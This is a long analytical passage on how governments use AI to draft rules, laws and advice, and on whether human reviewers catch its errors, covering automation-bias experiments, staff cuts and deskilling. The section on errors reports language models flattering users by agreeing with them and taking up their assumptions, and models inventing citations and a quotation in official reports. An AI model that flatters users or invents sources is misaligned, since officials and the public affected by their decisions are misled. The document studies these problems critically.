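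The department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. The rule was unpublished in January, and little is publicly known about what happened to it. The uses reported later are more modest. By August 2026, the department was using AI agents to sort public comments on its proposals and detect whether they were favourable, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Zerzan had called his department the "point of the spear" of a federal effort, but two of the administration's technology officials told ProPublica they doubted this, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

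### Virginia and the United Arab Emirates

In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, told all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, to scan their regulations and guidance for text they could streamline. The goal was to reduce regulation by a third, according to McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. The article also lists the US Department of Education and a campaign group in South Carolina as users of Vulcan's tools. In a comment under the article, Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied working with either, but he did not dispute the account of Virginia.

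Software is good at finding regulations that duplicate each other or require more than the statute they are based on. It has much less evidence for judging whether a requirement still prevents accidents, because prevented accidents leave no record. A numerical target makes this worse, because an agency told to cut a third of its regulations will have to cut rules that serve a purpose if removing duplicates is not enough.

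The United Arab Emirates announced a much wider plan in April 2025. Its cabinet approved a new office that is meant to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, use data to track each law's effects, and let AI suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The data could reveal effects that most legislatures never learn about. But the Emirates' federal assembly can advise on bills but not block them, so fewer people outside the government can stop a bad suggestion.

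### Why a court can strike down a rule

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how agencies make rules. An agency normally has to publish its proposal, consider the public's comments, and explain its final decision. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) explains that a rule fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

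That test comes from a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Department of Transportation itself had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without good enough reasons. An agency therefore needs good reasons to repeal a rule, just as it does to write one. Under another long-standing principle, the court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot make up for a poor preamble by offering a better argument later.

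Suppose the department proposes to abolish a yearly brake inspection for lorries. Its AI-drafted preamble cites a study finding that inspections prevent few crashes. A haulage firm comments that the study covered only vans. The final rule, also drafted by AI, replies that "the Department has considered this comment and finds the study applicable". A judge will look for the department's reason for that finding. If the reply gives none, and the department's files contain only a prompt and an output, the department has probably ignored an important part of the problem, and the rule would fail for the same reason if an official had written the reply.

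It is harder to say whether a rule is lawful when its written reasons are sound but no official thought them through. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that such a rule may also be unlawful. The law requires the agency to consider the evidence and respond to comments, and an official who only proofreads a model's text has arguably done neither. He calls these arguments reasonable but untested. The ruling on the humanities grants does not settle the question, because the judge relied on constitutional rights and on DOGE's lack of authority.

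Agency heads, however, have always signed rules that their staff or contractors wrote, and nobody expects them to have worked through every argument. US courts also generally presume that officials did their duty, and are reluctant to ask what an official was thinking. A challenger would first have to discover that a model wrote the text, which took a court order in the humanities case. The legal risk is therefore greatest for rules that contain visible mistakes, and an agency that used AI carefully and kept a record of its own reasoning would probably be safe.

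At a panel in July 2026, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade-union body, said that advanced AI systems are "black boxes", so a court may be unable to tell whether an agency reasoned its way from the evidence to its decision (reported in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). This matters less when a model only drafts the text, because a judge reviews the written reasons and the evidence, and can do that without knowing how the model produced the wording. The problem is more serious if the agency also uses a model to weigh the evidence, for example to decide which of 40,000 comments are significant. The agency may then never answer an important objection because no official saw it.

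The Harvard essay's rule of thumb is to avoid AI wherever checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one judgment by reading the judgment, but checking a claim that the rule fits all relevant precedent would mean researching the question from scratch. Checking how a model has sorted comments may also take as much effort as sorting them, although the essay suggests that an agency could test a model on the comments from an old rulemaking and compare the results with its own analysis from the time.

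### Advice with false references

A report to a minister is not binding, but the minister may still act on an error in it, and few readers look up the footnotes.

The consultancy Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 for a 2025 report on the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed.

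There is reason to doubt that reassurance. Rudge pointed out that the new version replaced single false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. The same problem arose when the lawyers deleted an invented case but kept the argument. A partial refund also does little for the department, which commissioned the report to find out whether an automated system was treating people lawfully.

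A British case from January 2026 had more direct consequences. West Midlands Police had advised a safety group in Birmingham on whether to admit supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match, and the group barred them. The police report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that the error came from an ordinary internet search. He then wrote to them that it came from Microsoft's Copilot, and retired within days. The police inspectorate found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already wanted. The invented match was one of several errors, so the group might have barred the supporters without it. People looking for support for a conclusion are unlikely to question a convenient claim, whether it comes from a person or from AI.

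Some advisers test a model before they rely on it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides Congress with non-partisan research, tested six models over two years by having them summarize about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1, a news service on Congress, reports that the models produced 3,000 summaries, which means fewer than 90 met the standards.

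The result fits Epoch AI's finding that strong models can do much of a task without producing anything an employer would accept as it stands. The pass rate is not a good estimate of what current models can do. Some of the models must have been up to two years old when Donfried gave the figure, and Donfried was asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and more staff. A failed summary may have needed only one sentence corrected, and the pass rate does not show how long corrections would have taken. CRS plans to test five more AI products in the 2027 financial year. If it also measures how long its analysts take to correct the summaries, Congress will learn whether the drafts are worth having.

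### Errors that no citation check will find

A model can also mislead officials without stating anything false. Language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* explains that sycophancy can come from the model or from the wording of the request, and that over a long conversation a model may start to treat the user's assumptions as established facts. Legislators are especially exposed to this. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives who often uses these tools, told McQue that legislators are often trying to build a case for something they want to pass.

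An official who asks an AI, "Why would a lower speed limit for lorries reduce deaths?" will get a list of reasons if the answer is a good one, and all of them may be true. An official who asks whether the lower limit would reduce deaths is more likely to hear that a gap in speed between lorries and cars can itself cause collisions. The briefing that results from the first question contains no error for a reviewer to find. The essay recommends that reviewers see the prompts as well as the output, which takes little effort and would expose a leading question at once. It also reports that Claude, when instructed to be candid, generally declined to argue for legal positions that were plainly wrong. This is encouraging, but policy disputes are mostly about weak or one-sided positions, which a model is less likely to refuse to argue for.

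Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that AI models will make new laws resemble old ones because the models were trained on existing laws. This risk is easy to overstate.

Drafters copy existing laws on purpose because courts have already settled what the familiar phrases mean. Priestley used an AI model to compare how other states protect the data they hold, and this led her to introduce a bill based on California's law. Copying is a bigger problem when the existing laws are poor or the subject is new. A legislature that asks a model for a law on AI agents may get one that reads like a normal statute but is based on laws about websites.

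Legislators may also draft laws about AI with the products of companies that have an interest in those laws. Priestley told McQue that she wonders whether a model would play down the risks of AI. When she asked for evidence of harm, she was surprised that it gave her some. Government Executive reports that J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen has a similar concern about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company, whose answers critics have found to match Musk's opinions. One legislator's experience is not evidence of a subtle bias, but it cannot rule one out, especially a bias that works by omission. Drafters could put the same question to models from several companies and compare the answers. This would reveal a bias in one company's model, but it might miss a bias that serves an interest all the companies share, such as avoiding liability.

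### The reply that people still check the draft

Calo does not think AI drafting is cause for panic. "A lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns," he told McQue, and AI might be better than some of them. Senior staff and then members read the drafts, and they have many chances to change the text. The Harvard essay makes a similar point about agencies, whose senior officials have always had to manage fallible subordinates.

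This reply is strong as long as the later readers read the draft carefully. If four people each notice half the errors, independently, one error in sixteen survives. If two of them don't check because they assume the others have, one in four survives. Several cases above suggest that careful reading is becoming scarcer. The lawyers in the House drafting office are less experienced than they used to be, and the Transportation Department has fewer lawyers than before.

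Some drafts can also bypass legal review. Burke introduced a "formatting only" track at the House office for people who bring their own text and do not want a lawyer to review it, to save his attorneys' time for clients who do. This is a sensible way to handle a backlog, but it also lets chatbot text reach the House floor without a drafting lawyer having examined it. In Vermont, Priestley worries that lobbyists might hand AI-written language directly to a committee chair, although she knows of no case of this happening. McQue found no rules requiring a human to write legislative text, and a later section discusses limits that California has proposed.

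A model's draft can also be harder to check than an intern's. An intern who does not understand a tax credit tends to write a clumsy clause about it, which warns the next reader to look closely, whereas a model's clause reads smoothly whether or not it is right. The reader can ask the intern where a definition came from, and the intern will know more next year. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, has observed that people who skip the writing can easily also skip the thinking.

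Cary Coglianese, a professor of law at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests having trained people and language models search the same draft bills for errors and inconsistencies, so that researchers can compare what each finds. A legislature could do this cheaply with old bills whose mistakes have since come to light, such as Estonia's gambling law, provided that the models' training data did not describe those mistakes.

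## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Governments routinely answer worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. In experiments, people catch some of the machine's errors but miss many others, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right. How often they make each mistake depends on how obvious the machine's errors are, how much time people have, and what else they know about the case.

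### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known reason to doubt human review comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs.

People are bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An official who ticks a box marked "reviewed" 200 times a day may likewise not notice what is in the documents.

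Taking over is also hard, because the operator needs more skill than usual when something has gone wrong, and automation has removed the daily practice that maintains that skill. (The next section discusses how skills decline over the years.) The operator also starts without a picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a finished decision lacks the feel for the case that an official gets from interviewing the claimant.

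Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it is impossible for a human to judge whether the computer is right. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gives a legal example. It tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The model applied precedent and ignored sympathy, which was legally irrelevant, while the judges were swayed by it. If those judges had been reviewing the model's decisions, some of their corrections would probably have been mistakes. This is only one case, though, and some people want human judges because they can feel sympathy.

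Review should be easier in a government office than in a control room. A reactor fault may leave the operator seconds to react, but a benefit decision can usually wait a day, and the official can telephone the claimant. Bainbridge's last irony still applies, however. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in. An office that buys a reliable system to save money is unlikely to spend more on training the people who check it.

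### Blind trust and selective trust

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

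The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more when it matches a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

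The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggested had made officials more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but the officials may also have guessed what the experiment was about and answered more carefully than they would at work.

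These results show that people did not defer to a machine more than to an expert. But a reviewer who defers too much to both will still let the machine's errors through, so the results offer only limited reassurance about human review.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers will overrule a bad recommendation if their intuition is sound, but biased intuition will lead them to overrule good ones.

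The largest of these experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

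One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Participants did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher overall than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time.

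Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the participants as showing algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But even the AI's weak influence changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove their nationality bias.

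The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The evidence supports that conclusion, but how participants were paid may explain part of the result. They earned money for picking good performers and nothing for being fair, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Employers that want reviewers to prevent discrimination therefore need to make it part of the reviewers' job.

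### Checking a chatbot's answers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of language models in benefits work, run in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations that help people apply for SNAP food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

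| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53-73% | 57% |
| 80-93% | 73% |
| 96-100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, and a good one helped a great deal. But wrong suggestions led caseworkers to give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly themselves. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 caseworkers in 100 would have answered correctly on their own, only about 25 would after seeing one.

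The caseworkers also rejected much good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 22% for the control group. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". They trusted the chatbot too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right, probably because they could not tell the difference. The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so caseworkers with a policy manual might do better. Government eligibility staff might also do better, because they work on far fewer programmes and so know more about SNAP.

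Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants chose which legal provision applied to illegal online content, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times as high when the AI's suggestion was completely off the subject as when it was a near miss. As with legal citations, near misses are likely to make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

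### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree partly because of who takes part in them. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The evidence was much weaker in studies that did find automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks.

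A comparison of military cadets with the general public suggests the same. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong AI advice in an identification task 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Training may explain the gap, but so may the academy's selection of students or their motivation to do well.

The automation bias seen in experiments with online workers may also affect officials. Online workers do poorly partly because they are paid by the task and hurry, and an official with a daily target has a similar reason to hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. Changing a decision in an office often takes extra effort too, because the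 official has to write down reasons, whereas accepting it takes one click.

The experiments also measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert, the Commission's researchers measured whether discrimination changed, and Gosciak and colleagues counted correct answers. Reviewers could do well on the first measure and badly on the other two. None of these experiments shows what share of errors reviewers in a real government office catch over months of routine work.

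### An invented example: a thousand decisions a day

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 3% of them wrong. Officials review every decision and catch 40% of the errors, so they correct 12 of the 30 wrong decisions and approve the other 18. Over 250 working days, they approve 4,500 wrong decisions.

Suppose the office halves the time for each review, and the officials catch half as many errors. Or suppose a better system makes fewer errors, but the officials become less alert because they rarely find one. The catch rates in these examples are assumptions.

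| Situation | Wrong decisions by the system | Share caught | Corrected | Sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 40% | 12 | 18 |
| Review time halved | 30 | 20% | 6 | 24 |
| Better system, reviewers as alert as before | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Better system, reviewers less alert | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
| Much better system, reviewers less alert | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

If each review originally took six minutes, halving that time saves 50 hours of work a day but results in six more wrong decisions. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) mentions this kind of pressure on overseers, who have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

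In the fourth row, the system makes a third fewer errors, but the public gains nothing because the reviewers' lapse in attention cancels the improvement. Once the system makes fewer than 18 errors a day, however, the public is better off than at the start even if the reviewers catch nothing. Inattentive review is therefore a poor argument against installing a much more accurate system, though it does give good reason not to rely on the reviewers.

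The office would find it hard to tell these situations apart, because it sees only the corrections. If corrections fall from 12 a day to 6, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped reading. To find out, someone has to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the AI's answer. The office could also plant known errors among the cases, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some cases are tests would probably reduce this loss of trust.

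So far the example assumes that reviewers never make a correct decision wrong, but the Los Angeles experiment gives reason to doubt this. If they wrongly change just 1% of the 970 correct decisions at the starting point, they add about 10 errors. Then 28 wrong decisions go out each day, compared with 30 without any review.

### Green's critique

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should not use.

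The second flaw, which is the more original part of his argument, is that human review can make a bad model seem acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a risk model that critics consider inaccurate and unfair. The agency replies that the model only advises and that an official decides every case. This seems to answer the critics, so the agency goes ahead without fixing the model. If the official then approves a bad recommendation, the agency and the company that sold the model can blame the official, who had a few minutes for the case and could not see how the model worked. A safeguard that fails can therefore do more harm than no safeguard, because without it the agency might have had to improve the model or abandon the plan.

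The argument applies to any office that says its staff make all the decisions, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does about the model it is testing on Universal Credit claims. Even if this is true, we can't tell from it how often the staff disagree with the model or how often they are right to do so. The court in the US humanities case refused to let the government shift responsibility to ChatGPT. Green worries that responsibility will instead shift to a junior official.

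Green wants governments to rely on what he calls institutional oversight instead of trusting individual reviewers, though he does not propose removing people from decisions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

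An article in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, argues that human oversight sometimes works. It cites child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who took control when their self-driving cars got into danger. Green himself notes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken scores for the risk of child abuse. The article also cites the millions of users who have spotted chatbots' false statements, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows how many false statements the same users believed.

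The article nevertheless reaches a conclusion close to Green's. It argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of whether human oversight works, and Green also wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it. They disagree mainly on whether a successful test is enough or the public must also approve the use of the algorithm. (A later section covers what the Act requires.)

Green's approach also has the drawback that public approval takes time. In Los Angeles, the best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 76%, and a long delay would hurt people who need food assistance. An agency could reasonably move faster with a tool that helps staff answer questions than with one that selects people for fraud investigations, because the two tools' mistakes differ so much in the harm they do and the chance of correcting them.

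### What helps reviewers

Critics of Green can also argue that reviewers fail because institutions give them poor conditions, and that better conditions would help. This is probably right, though the evidence is stronger for some remedies than for others.

Giving reviewers more time is the most obvious remedy, but it reduces the savings that justified the system. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that people tend to accept a model's output without checking it properly when their task demands more than they can process. Reviewers also need authority to act on their doubts. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The acting chairman in the humanities case doubted some of the cancellations but left the decision to DOGE.

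Independent information may matter more than either. Staff in Allegheny County could compare a score with what the caller had reported about the child, but a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with. Officials can preserve an independent view by reaching their own decision before they see the machine's. This also takes time, and Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made operators perform worse because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

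Explanations are an easier way to inform reviewers, but they have a poor record. They made no difference to the Dutch police officers. The design of the assistance may matter more. The experiment on illegal content compared conventional explanations with "evaluative" assistance, in which the AI sets out evidence for and against possible answers instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance as with conventional explanations. If 30% of people chose correctly with conventional explanations, for example, that odds ratio would raise the figure to about 82%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 4 to 28, but even an odds ratio of 4 would be a large improvement.

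The professionals in the Commission's study complained that they got no feedback, so they could not tell whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. However, the researchers who wrote in The Parliament Magazine found in their own experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after interacting with the algorithm and receiving an explanation of how it worked. Feedback may help more when it shows the right answer to a particular case, as a successful appeal does. But an official who wrongly refuses someone will not get that feedback if the person never appeals.

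Institutions can also use training to steer staff towards uses where errors are easier to see. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those given it with the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where the answers take more work to verify.

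A district with median exposure to trained judges who had JudgeGPT resolved 6.3% more cases a year than average, and appeals fell slightly. Mehmood and colleagues did not measure whether the judges caught JudgeGPT's errors, and the appeal rate is an imperfect substitute because many errors never lead to an appeal. Still, a judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph can see at once whether the meaning has changed, which is far easier than researching a point of law again.

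## How does everyday use turn into dependence?

Checking an AI system's work takes people who know how to do that work and have time to check it. An office can run short of them when it cuts staff, when staff lose skills through lack of practice, or when more cases arrive than people could handle by hand. Staff cuts are easy to document, although AI has seldom caused them. Evidence of lost skill is thin and comes mostly from outside government. Submissions to courts and agencies are rising quickly in several countries, and officials often blame AI, but nobody has established how much of the rise AI has caused.

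### Staff cuts that came before the AI

Nearly 378,000 people left 22 major US federal agencies during 2025, and the agencies hired about 127,000. Their combined workforce shrank by more than 11%, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The losses ranged from about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education.

These cuts came from presidential orders to shrink agencies, not from AI. Agencies carried them out through resignation incentives, layoffs and hiring limits, and the administration hoped AI would help make up for the lost staff. In August 2025, when more than 148,000 people had already left, the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, called AI "the number one thing" that would help with the shortages, according to Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal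 CIO says* (2025).

If an office loses 11% of its staff, each remaining person has to do about 12% more work to maintain the same output (1 ÷ 0.89 is roughly 1.12). *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a State Department official's October 2026 estimate that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. Even if staff spent all of that time on extra work, it would cover less than half of the shortfall. At the Department of Education, each remaining employee would have to do over 80% more. Software built for a particular job may save far more time than a general chatbot, but somebody has to build, test and maintain it.

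The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, increased its listed uses of AI from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early in 2025, its research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. The agency's chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half of the team left, The Washington Times (2026) reports from the same audit. The IRS still planned to use more AI and had no plan to replace the lost skills, though it agreed to write one. The suspended projects pose less risk of dependence than the 49 uses already in operation, which now have fewer people to oversee them.

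Staff shortages caused by cuts unrelated to AI can also become a reason to drop human review of its work. Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access rights and continuous network monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favours keeping people in the loop. Rojas was speaking about IT, where automatic monitoring can catch many problems, and his argument would be much more worrying in a benefit office.

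Some agencies have started hiring again. By August 2026 they had replaced 20,600 of the people who left under the deferred resignation programmes, which paid staff to go, according to an analysis described in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). The government's personnel office disputed the findings and pointed out that, on the same figures, agencies had not replaced about 85% of those who left. NOTUS's *DOGE is officially ending* reports that even the National Endowment for the Humanities, which lost two-thirds of its staff, was recruiting again in March. Where agencies are replacing staff, AI evidently did not cover all the work of the people who left.

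### New Zealand's target

In May 2026, New Zealand's government announced that it would cut around 8,700 public service jobs, 14% of the total, by mid-2029 and save NZ$2.4 billion, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* (2026). In the National Party's *Public service to be overhauled* (2026), ministers presented greater use of AI as part of the same overhaul.

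RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) goes through 16 official papers on the plan to cut the public service to 55,000 staff. The target was based on 1% of the population and the size of the public service in 2017, and AI was supposed to make it achievable. Officials warned that the target could increase the risks to performance and advised taking two more years. The Public Service Commissioner, Brian Roche, backed the faster timetable and wrote that the cut should be "seen as a minimum", so that the government would capture the full value of AI. The papers contain little detailed modelling of the savings or of what more AI would cost.

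The plan became an issue in the election campaign. *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026) reports that in October, cabinet papers suggested more than 11,000 jobs might have to go to stay under the cap, and the government told agency heads to model cuts of 15%. In *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild* (2026), the Public Service Association, the main public service union, blames earlier job cuts at the Ministry of Social Development for errors that wrongly reduced or stopped 14,450 people's benefits. The causal link is the union's own claim, and it is campaigning against the cuts.

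A simple test of whether AI caused job cuts is whether it was already doing the work when the jobs were cut. Neither the US reductions nor the New Zealand target passes this test. Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, worries that governments will use AI as an excuse for cuts. He told a panel covered by Government Executive that a company loses sales if it replaces its workers with poor AI, but a public agency has no such check, so the service just gets worse.

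The two kinds of staff cut lead to dependence in different ways. If AI already does the work, the office runs well until it loses the system, like the invented benefit office with its fifty officials. If managers only hope that AI will do the work, the office is short of staff immediately. Managers then have a strong motive to accept the first system offered as a solution, and fewer people to check whether it works.

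### Do people lose skills they no longer use?

The most discussed field study, published in 2025, concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It covered 19 experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

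*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists three objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but it could have causes other than AI.

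Experiments give researchers more control over who gets help, but the tasks are short and artificial. In a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though some of them may have been struggling anyway. The amount of reasoning people still did for themselves while help was available was a better predictor of how much they learned. This suggests that an office could reduce the harm by having staff attempt a problem before they see the AI's answer.

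According to the summary in *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested 52 novice programmers and found that those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The effect was strongest among those who used the AI passively, and the AI group as a whole saved no significant time. Debugging is similar to a reviewer's work, since both involve finding faults in something that looks finished.

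Recruiters, like caseworkers, judge applicants against criteria. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters said they feared they could not do parts of their job without AI. Others had used ChatGPT to learn about subjects they did not know. Interviews can show that people have lost confidence, but people who feel helpless without a tool may still be able to work without it.

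None of this evidence comes from studies of officials or lawyers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists the field evidence for lost skill as one contested study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings, but it also cites a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. Deskilling in government is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed fear, based on evidence from neighbouring fields.

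### AI can also teach

AI can build skill when its designers intend it to. A randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues, cited in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), found that students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from active learning in class. An ordinary office assistant is meant to give officials finished answers, without the work a tutor requires of learners.

AI also improves the work of people who would otherwise do badly, as it did for the Los Angeles caseworkers in the previous section. Someone applying for food assistance is better off with a caseworker who has a good chatbot, even if using it weakens the caseworker's memory.

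But a gain of this kind can create dependence even if staff lose no skills. In Los Angeles, caseworkers with the best chatbots got 76% of the questions right, against 49% for those without one. Once managers and claimants expect 76%, an office that loses the chatbot falls well short, even though its staff know as much as they did before they had it. The shortfall would be larger if staff had lost skills while using the chatbot, and smaller if the office had used it to train them.

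### How juniors learn to review

People also learn to judge unusual cases by handling routine ones. An official who has read several hundred ordinary pension claims notices a date that doesn't fit. If AI handles the ordinary claims, a new recruit sees only the difficult ones and the AI's finished drafts. A few years later, that recruit is expected to check those drafts without having worked through ordinary claims.

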